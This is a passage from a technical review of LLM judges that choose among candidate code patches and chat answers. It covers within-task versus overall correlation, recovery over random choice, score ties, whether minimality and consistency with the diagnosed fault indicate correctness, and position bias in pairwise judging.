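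Progress in judging patches without a reference is harder to measure, because studies use different patches and the agents that write them keep changing. Li's data allow one direct comparison. GPT-6 Sol accepted far fewer wrong patches than the older GPT-5 mini, but it also rejected more correct ones. Overall, it was better at telling them apart. Its acceptance rate was 38 points higher for correct patches than for wrong ones, compared with 21 points higher for GPT-5 mini. Some of this difference may reflect model size rather than age, as GPT-5 mini was small even for its time.

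A judge can improve results even when it is older than the models that wrote the code. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among three patches by newer models and reached 78.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a recovery of about 25%.

Newer models have not improved at every kind of judgment about code. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on rating code summaries, commit messages and code readability. None was consistently closer to human ratings than the older judges from the original studies, which included GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. These ratings are partly a matter of taste, and the human raters often disagreed with one another, so the result is weak evidence about whether newer judges are better at recognising correct code.

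Better agents also make a judge's task harder. If the pattern in Li's data holds over time, an unchanged judge will become less able to tell good patches from bad ones as agents improve, and its accuracy on an older agent's patches will overstate its accuracy on a newer agent's.

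## Why can a judge with good average agreement pick the wrong candidate?

The pair accuracies in the last section come from comparing two answers to the same task. Developers often check a judge differently, by having it score candidates from many tasks and calculating how closely the scores follow the true results. This overall figure can be high even when the judge is useless for choosing among candidates for the same task, because telling easy tasks from hard ones also raises it.

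Suppose an agent writes ten patches for an easy bug, nine of them correct, and ten for a hard bug, only one of them correct. A judge gives every patch for the easy bug an 8 and every patch for the hard bug a 3. Across all 20 patches, the scores correlate with correctness at 0.8. But a selector only compares patches for the same bug, and those all have the same score. The selector has to choose at random, so its recovery is 0%.

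### Separating the task from the candidate

Landesberg splits the judge's score S and the true quality O of candidate i on task x into two parts each:

S(x, i) = m_S(x) + d_S(x, i)

O(x, i) = m_O(x) + d_O(x, i)

Here m is the average over all candidates for the task, and d is how far one candidate is above or below that average. The within-task correlation is the correlation between d_S and d_O. Only these deviations matter for selection, because adding the same amount to every candidate's score doesn't change which one ranks first. The overall correlation between S and O depends on both the task averages and the deviations.

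How much a judge recovers can't be calculated from its overall correlation alone. Landesberg shows that for any overall correlation between 0 and 1, there is a case in which the judge recovers almost nothing and another in which it recovers almost everything.

An overall agreement figure can mislead, as an example from machine translation shows. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) compares ways of measuring how well automatic translation scores agree with human ratings. One of the scoring models receives only the source text, so it cannot tell two translations of the same text apart. It scored 0 and ranked 25th on two of the agreement measures, but scored 0.262 and ranked 13th on another.

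The same thing happens with code. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) tested ways of predicting whether a program is correct without running it, using signals from inside two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. One signal was the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked if the program is correct. Predictors of program correctness carried over from one benchmark to another better than predictors of whether the model's own verdict was right. But they did this largely by identifying problems that the model tends to fail, and they had limited ability to rank programs written for the same problem.

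### A judge tested on 5,000 prompts

In March 2026, Landesberg measured both kinds of agreement on chat answers. The paper illustrates the problem with four answers to one prompt, whose true qualities are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect selector would pick the 0.90 answer. If the judge gives all four the same score, the selector picks one at random and gets about 0.74 on average, the same as with no judge.

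The study used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models, with four candidate answers per prompt. Two came from Llama 3.3 70B with identical instructions, one from the same model with different instructions, and one from the larger Llama 3.1 405B. The judge, identified in the paper as GPT-5, scored each answer with a whole number from 0 to 100, without an explanation. Each answer also had a reference label between 0 and 1, which stood in for its true quality.

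The overall correlation between the judge's scores and the labels was 0.47, but the within-task correlation was only 0.27. Choosing the answer the judge scored highest recovered 21.0% of the possible gain over random choice. The judge picked the answer with the best label 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

Most of the variation was between prompts. Differences among answers to the same prompt made up only 26% of the variance in the judge's scores and 19% of the variance in the labels. Their contribution to the overall correlation was therefore:

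0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19) ≈ 0.06

The other 0.41 came from agreement about which prompts had better answers on average. With the same variances, the overall correlation would still be about 0.41 for a judge that ranked each prompt's answers at random, and only about 0.63 for one whose deviations matched the labels perfectly.

In an idealised case, recovery equals the within-task correlation. Suppose that, for each task, the candidates' true qualities and the judge's scores are both normally distributed, with a correlation of ρ (rho) between them. If both are measured in standard deviations from their means, a candidate with score s has an expected quality of ρs. The highest of n scores is, on average, as far above the mean as the highest of n true qualities, so the selector gains ρ times as much as the oracle for any number of candidates.

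This would predict that Landesberg's judge recovers about 27%, six points more than it achieved. Landesberg attributes the gap mainly to ties. The judge used only about 20 different scores, and two answers to the same prompt received the same score 66.5% of the time, whereas their labels tied only 16.1% of the time. At least two answers shared the top score for 99% of prompts. The judge's scores also changed little with differences in quality. An answer whose label was 10 points higher relative to the others for that prompt (on a 100-point scale) scored only 1.8 points higher on average.

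A smaller test came closer to the usual situation, in which one model produces all the candidates. Llama 3.3 70B wrote four answers to each of 24 prompts, GPT-4.1 mini judged them, and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference labels. The overall correlation was 0.70, but recovery was only 2.2%. The exact figure means little with so few prompts, but the test shows that a judge with a high overall correlation can still choose barely better than chance.

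### Good enough for a leaderboard

Weak scores can still be useful for comparing whole systems. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) used a cheap judge, GPT-4.1 nano, to rank five systems by average answer quality on about 5,000 prompts. It corrected the judge's scale using reference labels for 5% of the answers. The corrected scores put the better system first in about 99% of pairs, though some comparisons were easy because one of the five systems was deliberately bad.

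Averages over thousands of prompts are reliable because errors on individual answers largely cancel out. A selector makes a separate decision for each task, so it doesn't benefit from this averaging.

Correcting the scale does not help a selector either. If the correction only stretches or compresses the scale, the same candidate still scores highest. When Landesberg applied such a correction to five judges, the overall correlation rose by 23% on average, but recovery fell by only 0.3 percentage points. A developer who looked only at the correlation would think the judges had become much better at choosing.

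### Five judges on the same prompts

Landesberg compared the five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-task correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The overall correlation was higher than the within-task correlation for every judge. Recovery was close to the within-task correlation, as the idealised case predicts, and differed from it by at most about six points.

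The overall correlation still ranked the five judges in the same order as recovery did, while the within-task correlation swapped Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 mini. The overall correlation may therefore be a reasonable guide to which judge is best on a fixed set of candidates, but it is a poor guide to how much the judge will improve on random choice.

### Does comparing answers directly help?

If ties are a large part of the problem, asking the judge which of two answers is better should help. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs of answers, again naming GPT-5 as the judge. When the judge scored each answer separately, the scores tied on 59.8% of the pairs, and choosing by them recovered 21.1% of the possible gain. When it compared the two answers directly, it declared a tie only 3.9% of the time, and recovery rose to 61.2%. Where the separate scores had tied but the labels differed, the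 direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time. About 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which raised recovery for both methods.

A stricter test in the paper's appendix gave the opposite result. The judge had to choose among four answers, either by scoring each one or by comparing them in pairs. Comparing all six pairs used more than twice as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as scoring, so the test also included a version with only four comparisons. The table shows the recovery for each method.

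| Judge | Prompts | Four separate scores | All six comparisons | Four comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

Separate scores did best for both judges, even though they cost less than the full set of comparisons. The samples are small, and Landesberg gives no margins of error. Four comparisons also did better than six, which is odd because the extra two should add information. The test therefore gives no reason to use pairwise judging among four answers, but it is only weak evidence that pairwise judging does harm.

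With separate scores, GPT-5 recovered 79.8% here but only 21.0% in the main study. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of almost 60 points, even with a sample of only 40 prompts.

### Who made the reference labels?

The answer may lie in how the data was produced. Landesberg does not explain where the labels came from. They do not seem to come from people, although Chatbot Arena is known for its users' votes. Landesberg and Narayan describe what appears to be the same dataset, with the same source of prompts and the same five systems. They report that the labels are quality scores from GPT-5 and that the cheap judge is GPT-4.1 nano. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) reports the same two models, based on the documentation of a public sample of the data.

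If this is right, the main study compared GPT-5's scores with labels from the same version of GPT-5. A correlation of 0.47 would then be surprisingly low, especially since GPT-5.2 reached 0.87. The main study also lists GPT-5 at temperature 0, which makes a model's output as predictable as possible, but Landesberg and Narayan report that this setting was not available for GPT-5 when they ran their experiment.

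One possible explanation is that the main study's scores actually came from GPT-4.1 nano. In a separate test with labels from GPT-5.2, Landesberg found that GPT-4.1 nano had an overall correlation of 0.49 and a within-task correlation of 0.29, almost the same as the main judge's. Neither paper confirms this explanation, but if it is correct, the 21.0% describes a small, cheap model, and much of the improvement on the 7,000 pairs may have come from switching to a stronger judge rather than from comparing answers directly. It would also explain why the improvement disappeared in the stricter test, where each judge used both methods.

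The labels are also noisy, because GPT-5 scored each answer only once, at a setting that allows some randomness. Two of the four answers came from the same model with the same instructions, so they were probably often about equally good. Sometimes an answer got the best label by chance, which no judge could predict. This makes the measured recovery lower than it would be with more reliable labels. On the other hand, GPT-5.2 may have benefited from scoring answers much as its predecessor, GPT-5, does.

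Overall and within-task agreement differ because of how they are calculated, regardless of who made the labels, but the sizes of the effects depend on the labels. Here the labels are a model's grades of chat answers, so 21.0% and 69.4% don't estimate how well a judge would choose among patches that hidden tests can check.

### Easy wrong answers flatter a judge

The dataset also contains a fifth, deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, written by a model. Landesberg left these answers out of the main results. Including them raised the same judge's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at choosing among the other four.

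Even recovery is affected. Suppose the four answers in the earlier example, with qualities 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, are joined by a fifth with a quality of 0.10. Random choice now gets 0.61 on average. A judge that rejects the terrible answer and ties the other four still gets 0.74, and the oracle still gets 0.90. The judge's recovery has risen from 0% to 45%, even though it only avoided an answer that almost any check would have caught.

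Sood found the same contrast in the public sample. The judge gave equal scores to 12 of 14 pairs of answers from the same model with the same instructions. When one of the answers was deliberately bad, it gave equal scores to only 2 of 20 pairs and scored the better answer higher in the other 18.

For code, the equivalent of a deliberately bad answer is a patch that edits an unrelated file or breaks the project's existing tests. Many selectors filter out such patches before the judge sees them, so a benchmark that includes them credits the judge for rejecting patches that a filter would already have removed. A fair test includes only patches that pass the filters.

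The test patches should also come from the agent the judge will assess, since Li's judges were more lenient towards wrong patches from stronger agents. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) similarly warns that, for models that score outputs during training, measured accuracy may be misleading if the test outputs differ substantially from those the models will score in use.

### What should an audit of a selector report?

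The most useful figure is recovery. When the patches for a bug are all correct or all wrong, the selector, random choice and the oracle have the same success rate on it. These bugs cancel out of recovery, but they can make the raw success rate look very good or very bad.

Pair accuracy is no substitute for recovery, because it counts every mistake equally, while recovery also depends on how much worse the chosen attempt was. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), which tests models that score robots' attempts at a task, reports both measures. GPT-4o preferred the better of two attempts 65.0% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 64.9% of the time. But the attempts that Claude chose were slightly better on average, giving a recovery of 38%, compared with 36% for GPT-4o.

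The difference grows with the number of candidates. If a judge is right about 80% of pairs and its errors are independent, the one correct patch among ten will beat all nine wrong ones only about 13% of the time (0.8⁹). A judge's errors are usually not independent, so the real figure may be much higher, but it can't be calculated from pair accuracy alone. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for scoring models, therefore also reports how often the preferred answer ranks above all the alternatives.

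Several other figures help explain why a selector does well or badly:

- The within-task correlation or, for patches that simply pass or fail, the chance that a correct patch scores higher than a wrong one for the same bug. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) reports this chance separately for each of 83 coding problems. For CodeScaler-8B, a trained scoring model, it averaged 86.5% and was above 50% on 96% of the problems, so a model that never runs the code can rank solutions to the same problem well.
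- The share of tasks on which candidates tie for the top score. A high share means that much of the selection is random, and that a finer scale or a direct comparison might help.
- The results without the easiest wrong candidates, if the benchmark contains any.
- A margin of error based on the number of tasks. Ten patches for the same bug do not provide as much evidence as ten patches for different bugs.

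Landesberg also suggests that choosing among four answers becomes worthwhile at a within-task correlation of about 0.4. This threshold is rough. By the same analysis, a correlation of 0.17 should be enough for a recovery of 25%, but the main judge had a correlation of 0.27 and recovered only 21%. Measuring recovery directly is safer if there are enough tasks. With labels for a tenth of the 5,000 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the main judge's recovery ran from 17% to 29%. An audit of a few dozen tasks would be much less precise and could detect only large differences between selectors.

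## Do alignment, minimality and consistency indicate correctness?

InfCode-C++'s judge scores patches on alignment with the bug report, minimality and consistency with the diagnosed fault. Dong and colleagues do not publish these scores, so readers cannot tell which criteria separate correct patches from wrong ones. Other studies suggest that the three differ a lot in how well they indicate correctness. Alignment with the bug report is closest to what the hidden tests check, but judges often assess it wrongly. Patch size is a weak guide to which of several patches for the same bug is correct. Consistency is only as reliable as the diagnosis, and InfCode-C++ found the right function for fewer than half of the issues.

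### Alignment with the specification

Alignment means that the code does what its description requires. A judge that could measure alignment perfectly would hardly need to consider minimality or consistency, but judges often reject code that meets its requirements.

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested five models on more than 700 small programming tasks from the HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs benchmarks. Each task came with one correct program and one buggy one. The models read the requirement and one program at a time, and judged whether the program met the requirement without running it. The shortest prompt asked only for "yes" or "no". A second prompt also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and corrected code whenever the answer was "no".

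GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct HumanEval programs with the shortest prompt, 58.5% when it had to explain its answer, and 73.2% when it also had to propose a fix. On MBPP, the three figures were 35.9%, 74.1% and 87.9%. The table shows how each model's results on HumanEval changed from the shortest prompt to the longest.

| Judge | Correct programs rejected | Buggy programs accepted | Implied pair accuracy |
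|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% → 73.2% | 2.4% → 0% | 86% → 63% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2% → 36.0% | 2.4% → 0.6% | 86% → 82% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% → 34.1% | 8.5% → 5.5% | 83% → 80% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% → 48.8% | 6.7% → 4.9% | 79% → 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% → 84.1% | 17.1% → 6.1% | 63% → 55% |

The last column applies the earlier formula for turning accept and reject rates into pair accuracy, with ties settled at random.

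Strictness harms a selector by producing ties. With the longest prompt, GPT-4o rejected every buggy program, but it also rejected the correct one on 73.2% of the tasks, where the selector would have to guess. A graded score might separate two rejected programs, but Jin and Chen did not test this.

More elaborate prompts do not always hurt, since explanations slightly helped DEI. One difference is that DEI's judge reasons before it scores, whereas Jin and Chen's prompts ask for the verdict first. An explanation given after the verdict cannot inform it, but asking for one may still push the model towards finding fault.

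Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 false rejections by the reasons the models gave. In nearly half (48.2%), the models claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would show the error. In another 14.1%, they relied on a requirement that the task did not contain. They alleged a mistake at a boundary, such as "less than" instead of "at most", in 13.2% and misread the task in 11.7%. They rarely complained about style or speed.

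These results seem to conflict with Li's, in which judges accepted many wrong patches. The code being judged probably explains much of the difference. Jin and Chen used short functions with known bugs, which are easier to spot than the errors in a strong agent's patch. Their models are also older than Li's. A judge can make both kinds of error, as GPT-6 Sol did in Li's study.

Running the judge's proposed fix can expose false rejections. If the original program and the "fixed" one both pass the tests and behave the same way, the fix was unnecessary, and Jin and Chen change the verdict to "yes". With the longest prompt, this reduced GPT-4o's false rejections on HumanEval from 70.7% to 23.2%, while false acceptances rose from 0% to 1.8%. But the check used the benchmark's own tests, which a selector would not have.

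### Developers also disagree

A judge needs to know what counts as a valid fix, and experienced developers do not always agree on that. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied this at Google in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*. Three of the researchers assessed 52 patches for five bugs. Every patch made the failing test pass, and the raters had all seen the bug report and the developers' fix. Each rater first wrote a rubric, a list of what a valid fix must do, and then marked every patch valid or invalid.

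Their agreement was poor, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.31 (0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). They disagreed mainly because they identified different root causes, differed in how much unnecessary change they tolerated, held different views on requirements beyond the program's behaviour, and misunderstood the code. Much of the disagreement came from the rubrics. When a rater assessed the same patches again with a colleague's rubric, the two sets of verdicts had a kappa of only 0.35 to 0.49. The three then wrote shared rubrics from a common template, and three new raters who used them reached a kappa of 0.66.

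Shi and colleagues next tested Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge on 115 patches for 48 bugs. The model drafted a rubric for each bug from the bug report and the developers' fix, and people corrected it. With the corrected rubrics, the judge agreed with the human consensus on 78% of the patches (a kappa of 0.57). On the 81 patches where the human raters had agreed from the start, it matched them 87% of the time (a kappa of 0.75).

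The judge was usually too lenient when it erred. It accepted 22 of the 71 invalid patches and rejected about 3 of the 44 valid ones. Human raters had initially disagreed about 14 of the 22 invalid patches it accepted.

With the uncorrected drafts, the judge's kappa fell sharply to 0.38, partly because the drafts required fixes to be too similar to the developers' own. Giving the judge the developers' fix instead of a rubric resulted in a kappa of 0.39. A selector has neither a known fix nor a rubric based on one, so its judge must work out the requirements from the bug report, which may be too vague. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) notes that some issue statements leave requirements unclear, which can lead repair tools to write incorrect patches.

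### Minimality

Few studies directly test whether the smallest candidate is correct. The clearest evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who compared their patch-combining method with simpler rules, including one that always picks the shortest patch while avoiding patches that create new files.

On SWE-bench Verified, with candidates from six repair systems, the shortest patch was correct for 382 of the 500 tasks. Random choice would average 388 and the oracle would reach 443, so the rule's recovery was about −11%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, with patches from seven models, the shortest patch was correct for 209 of 300 tasks, compared with 212.3 for random choice and 263 for the oracle, a recovery of about −7%. These losses are small enough to be due to chance, but there is no evidence here that choosing the shortest patch helps.

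The rule did help on Defects4J, where it chose a patch that passed the tests for 62 of 371 bugs, compared with 47.3 for random choice. About half of the candidates did not compile. Shorter patches may have been less likely to break the build, but Yang and colleagues did not test this.

They also examined 42 SWE-bench cases in which an intermediate version of their method had picked a wrong patch while a similar, correct one was available. A correct patch was shorter than the chosen one in 24 cases and longer in 28. (Some cases count towards both figures.)

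Small patches look better in comparisons across different bugs. *Kozuchi Agent* solved 81.7% of tasks when its patch changed one to four lines, but only 41.7% when it changed more than 100. The relationship was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the difficulty of each task, which was estimated mainly from other systems' results. *OmniCode* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, similarly reports that successful patches were simpler than unsuccessful ones. Hard bugs tend to need larger patches, and agents fail on them more often, so patch size can predict failure across bugs without helping to choose among patches for one bug.

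Minimality may still be a reasonable way to break ties. The selector in *Kozuchi Agent* uses it when patches do about equally well on the tests, which happened on 304 of 495 tasks. The paper does not compare this with breaking those ties at random, so the benefit is unknown.

### Over-editing by agents

Agents write larger patches than developers. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) compared successful patches from 28 repair systems with the developers' fixes on SWE-bench Verified. The median system changed about 2.2 times as many lines as the developers did. The 12 systems that solved the most tasks wrote larger patches, relative to the developers' fixes, than the 12 that solved the fewest. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that size is a sign of failure, but because the comparison is between systems, it does not show that larger patches are more often correct.

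Much of the extra material in agents' patches is tests and documentation. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined 7,660 successful patches by 18 models in GitHub's Copilot command-line agent. They undid one block of changes at a time and reran the task's tests to see whether the patch still worked. On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers, but 61% of the extra edits were tests and 13% were documentation. The agents' tests were often useful, catching 68% of the small bugs that the researchers planted in the repaired code for 271 of the tasks. A judge that simply prefers fewer changed lines would penalise a patch for including such tests.

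On average, 11% of the code blocks in the agents' patches were unnecessary for passing the tests, compared with about 14% in developers' patches. Unnecessary code can do harm, since 89% of the blocks that Goel and colleagues examined further were found to change the program's behaviour. But their data cover only successful patches, so they cannot show whether wrong patches contain more unnecessary code.

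Models are also not very good at recognising unnecessary code. When Goel and colleagues asked models to justify each edit in their own patches and drop the rest, the models found only 35.5% of the unnecessary blocks, and about a third of what they dropped was needed. The tests an agent can see don't reliably identify unnecessary code either. Removing every block that was not required by the agent's own tests or the repository's existing tests broke 11% of the patches. Luo and colleagues saw similar losses when they asked Claude 4.5 Sonnet to shrink patches from four repair systems, with each system solving 29 to 44 fewer tasks. A smaller model they trained to shrink patches removed most of the excess, and the systems generally solved as many tasks as before or more.

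Asking an agent to make small changes while it writes a patch is different from choosing the smallest patch afterwards. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted bugs in 400 short Python functions, so that the smallest fix was known. GPT-5.4 added 60 lines to fix one bug that needed a one-line change, and both fixes passed the tests. Telling models to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced excess editing by about a third across 50 model settings and raised pass@1 by 2.3 percentage points. However, among the 28 systems that Luo and colleagues studied, those explicitly told to make small changes did not write smaller patches than the others. Those systems differed in many other ways, and their tasks were much larger.

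Minimality is a good measure of how easy a patch is to review. In a study by Zhu and colleagues, three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs. When a majority agreed on which repair was easier to review, they chose the one with less excess editing 94.8% of the time. This is a good reason to prefer the smaller of two correct patches, but it does not help establish which patches are correct.

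The right size also depends on the task. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) reports that Claude Opus's successful patches were larger than the reference solutions on one benchmark and smaller on another. Some developers have dropped minimality as a criterion. In the study by Shi and colleagues, reviewers removed requirements such as "changes must be minimal" from the draft rubrics because a correct fix did not need to meet them. The selector in *Chronos Enables Code Agents to Reason over Software Evolution* (2026) assesses logical correctness without regard to patch length.

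### Consistency with the diagnosed fault

Consistency compares a patch with the system's own account of what is broken and where. If that account is right, the comparison can expose patches that only hide a symptom. Shi and colleagues' judge rejected 219 of 504 patches that had passed the test for the reported bug. In 26.6% of the rejections, it cited a failure to address the root cause. Some patches, for example, suppressed an error report instead of removing the error. But the judge was given the root cause in a rubric that people had checked against the developers' fix.

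InfCode-C++ has to rely on its own diagnosis. With GPT-5, it found the right file for 55.10% of issues and the right function for 42.10%. When the diagnosis is wrong, the criterion can reward a patch for changing the wrong code. Dong and colleagues do not report how many issues these rates cover. Neither rate corresponds to a whole number of the benchmark's 129 issues, so they may come from a subset.

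The criterion may also help little when the diagnosis is right. InfCode-C++ writes all ten patches after choosing a suspected location, so most of them probably agree with the diagnosis. The vote can then mark down only the patches that don't, and if the diagnosis is wrong, those may be the only ones in the right place.

Even a correct location often leaves the choice open. In 35 of the 42 cases that Yang and colleagues examined, a correct patch edited the same files as the wrong one that their method had chosen. Telling such patches apart requires an understanding of the cause, which is harder for models than noticing that something fails. When GPT-4o correctly rejected a buggy HumanEval program in Jin and Chen's study, its explanation matched the known symptom 98.2% of the time but the known type of bug only 59.1% of the time. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the figures were 97.5% and 65.0%. (GPT-4o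 also did the matching, so these figures are approximate.)

Tests could catch some of these errors before the vote, but InfCode-C++ built a test that reproduced the bug for only 28.81% of issues. The project's existing tests are a weak substitute. Of the 126 tasks that *Kozuchi Agent* failed to solve, 115 ended with a patch that did not fix the bug, and only six with one that broke an existing test. The count of six would be higher among unfiltered patches, because the agent's selector favoured patches that passed existing tests.

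### How the wrong patch can win

An invented example shows how the three criteria can combine to favour a wrong patch. Suppose a program crashes while printing a report if the user has not set a time zone. The cause is in another file, where the code that loads the settings should fill in a default time zone but does not. The system's diagnosis names the printing function, because that is where the crash occurs. Three patches reach the vote:

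- A one-line guard in the printing function skips the dates when there is no time zone. The crash stops, but the report now has no dates.
- A root-cause fix in the settings file fills in the default time zone.
- A broad rewrite replaces the date handling in both files and breaks a feature that exports reports.

Only the root-cause fix is correct. The judge scores each criterion out of ten:

| Patch | Alignment | Minimality | Consistency | Total |
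|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line guard | 7 | 10 | 9 | 26 |
| Root-cause fix | 8 | 7 | 5 | 20 |
| Broad rewrite | 8 | 3 | 6 | 17 |

With equal weights, the guard wins by six points. Because it is a small edit at the place where the crash occurs, it gains points both for its size and for matching the diagnosis.

If minimality is dropped, the guard still leads the root-cause fix by 16 to 13, and if consistency is dropped, it leads by 17 to 15. Using alignment alone eliminates the guard but leaves the root-cause fix, which is the correct one, tied with the rewrite. If minimality and consistency keep equal weights, the root-cause fix wins only when alignment counts more than seven times as much as either of them.

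A better diagnosis would help more. If it had named the settings file, the guard and the root-cause fix might have swapped consistency scores, and the fix would then have won 24 to 22 with equal weights. A reproducing test could also have removed the guard before the vote, but only if it checked that the dates appear in the report, because the guard would pass a test that checked only for the crash.

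## Do order and presentation change the vote?

The criteria in the last section concern the patch itself. A judge's vote can also depend on things that don't affect whether the patch works, such as the order of the candidates, variable names, claims made in code comments, and the wording of the judge's instructions.

### Measuring position bias

The standard test shows the judge the same two candidates twice, in opposite orders, and requires a choice each time. When one candidate is correct and the other is wrong, there are four possible results. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs:

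| Judge's two verdicts | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Correct candidate both times | 50 |
| Wrong candidate both times | 10 |
| First slot both times | 30 |
| Second slot both times | 10 |

In the last two rows, the judge's verdict flips when the candidates swap places, so the flip rate is the sum of those rows, 40% (30 + 10). The judge picks the correct candidate in 80 pairs when it comes first, but only 60 when it comes second. This 20-point accuracy gap is the difference between the same two rows (30 − 10).

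The flip rate can therefore be high even when the accuracy gap is small. If the last two rows had 20 pairs each, the gap would be zero, but 40% of the verdicts would still depend on the order.

Flip rates vary widely between judges. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges on 1,200 pairs each and found rates from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. A judge that chose at random would flip on 50% of pairs, and one that always chose the first slot would flip on all of them.

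The slot a judge favours also varies. *BayesJudge* (2026) looked at cases in which the order of two summaries affected a judge's verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second slot in both orders in 794 of 908 cases, and the first slot in both orders in one. GPT-4o mini also favoured the second slot, by 273 cases to 27. But in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a small study, GPT-4o mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. Developers therefore cannot rely on one measurement of a model's bias to correct for it everywhere.

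### What averaging both orders can fix

Suppose a judge scores how strongly it prefers candidate X to candidate Y, with negative scores favouring Y. Let q be the part of the score that comes from the candidates' content, and b the part that comes from being in the first slot. The score is q + b when X is first and q − b when X is second, so the average of the two is q. For example, if the scores are +6 and then −2, q is +2, which favours X, and b is 4.

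Averaging removes the slot effect b as long as it is the same in both orders, but it cannot improve q. If the judge detects no difference between the candidates, q is zero and the average is a tie. If an error in the judge's reading of the code makes q favour the wrong candidate, averaging still picks that candidate.

Many judges output a winner but no score for how strong the preference is. If such a judge picks a different winner when the order is swapped, each candidate gets one vote, and the selector has to break the tie another way.

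*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) measured the accuracy of four judges on JudgeBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with known correct choices. The judges were right on 47% to 51% of the pairs where their verdict flipped, which is almost inevitable because exactly one of the two verdicts on a flipped pair is right. Accuracy was higher, at 60% to 69%, on the pairs where their verdict stayed the same, but this still means that 31% to 40% of the stable verdicts were wrong.

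The same paper trained simple classifiers on the judges' internal activations to predict, from a single order, whether a judge's choice would flip if the candidates were swapped. The classifiers did better than predictions based on other features, such as which slot the judge had chosen. They might make a second call unnecessary, but only for models whose internals are accessible.

Swapping is harder when the judge sees every candidate in one prompt, as in Augment's selector, because three patches can appear in six orders and ten in more than 3.6 million. A selector could instead rotate a list of ten so that each patch appears once in every slot, which takes ten calls.

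### Order effects on code

In CodeJudgeBench, by Jiang, Chen and colleagues, one judge's accuracy changed by 14 points when the two answers were swapped, so it must have changed its choice on at least 14% of pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and RM-R1-32B were more accurate on all three tasks when the correct answer came second. Qwen3-32B did better with the correct answer first in code generation, but second in code repair. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate judge, was also the least affected by order.

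Position bias may do more harm when a candidate has to win several comparisons. AceReason-Nemotron-14B and Qwen3-14B were about equally accurate on single pairs of programs (73% and 72%), but in the stricter test with five answers by Gemini 2.5 Pro, AceReason succeeded 30% of the time and Qwen3-14B 37%. Jiang, Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to AceReason's stronger position bias. This is plausible because a single loss in the position the judge disfavours is enough to fail the test, but they did not test the explanation separately.

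Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, tested 13 judges on code that developers had compared in their own work. The judges had to predict which of two completions, edits or chat answers the developer preferred. The study therefore measures agreement with developers, who may have preferred incorrect code.

For five of the judges, the table gives both the accuracy of the verdicts that stayed the same in both orders and the accuracy over all pairs. Flipped verdicts apparently count as wrong in the second figure, since it falls far below 50%.

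| Judge | Completions | Edits | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68% / 56% | 54% / 39% | 65% / 52% |
| GPT-5 | 63% / 54% | 53% / 41% | 62% / 52% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66% / 41% | 52% / 29% | 65% / 45% |
| Skywork Critic 70B (trained to judge) | 63% / 49% | 56% / 32% | 62% / 52% |
| Atla Selene 1 Mini (trained to judge) | 59% / 38% | 52% / 32% | 64% / 19% |

Mittal and colleagues report that the gap between the two figures was 10 to 45 points for models trained to judge and 8 to 24 points for general-purpose models, except Llama 3.1 70B, which had a gap of 39 points on chat. Training a model to judge did not make it less sensitive to order.

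These gaps overstate the accuracy that a selector would lose, because it can choose at random when a verdict flips. Doing so would raise Claude Sonnet 4's score on completions from 56% to about 65%. But on edits, even the verdicts that didn't flip matched the developers' choices only 52% to 56% of the time. Edits were hard to judge partly because people disagreed about them too. On 30 edits that other people also rated, the majority agreed with the original developer only 67% of the time.

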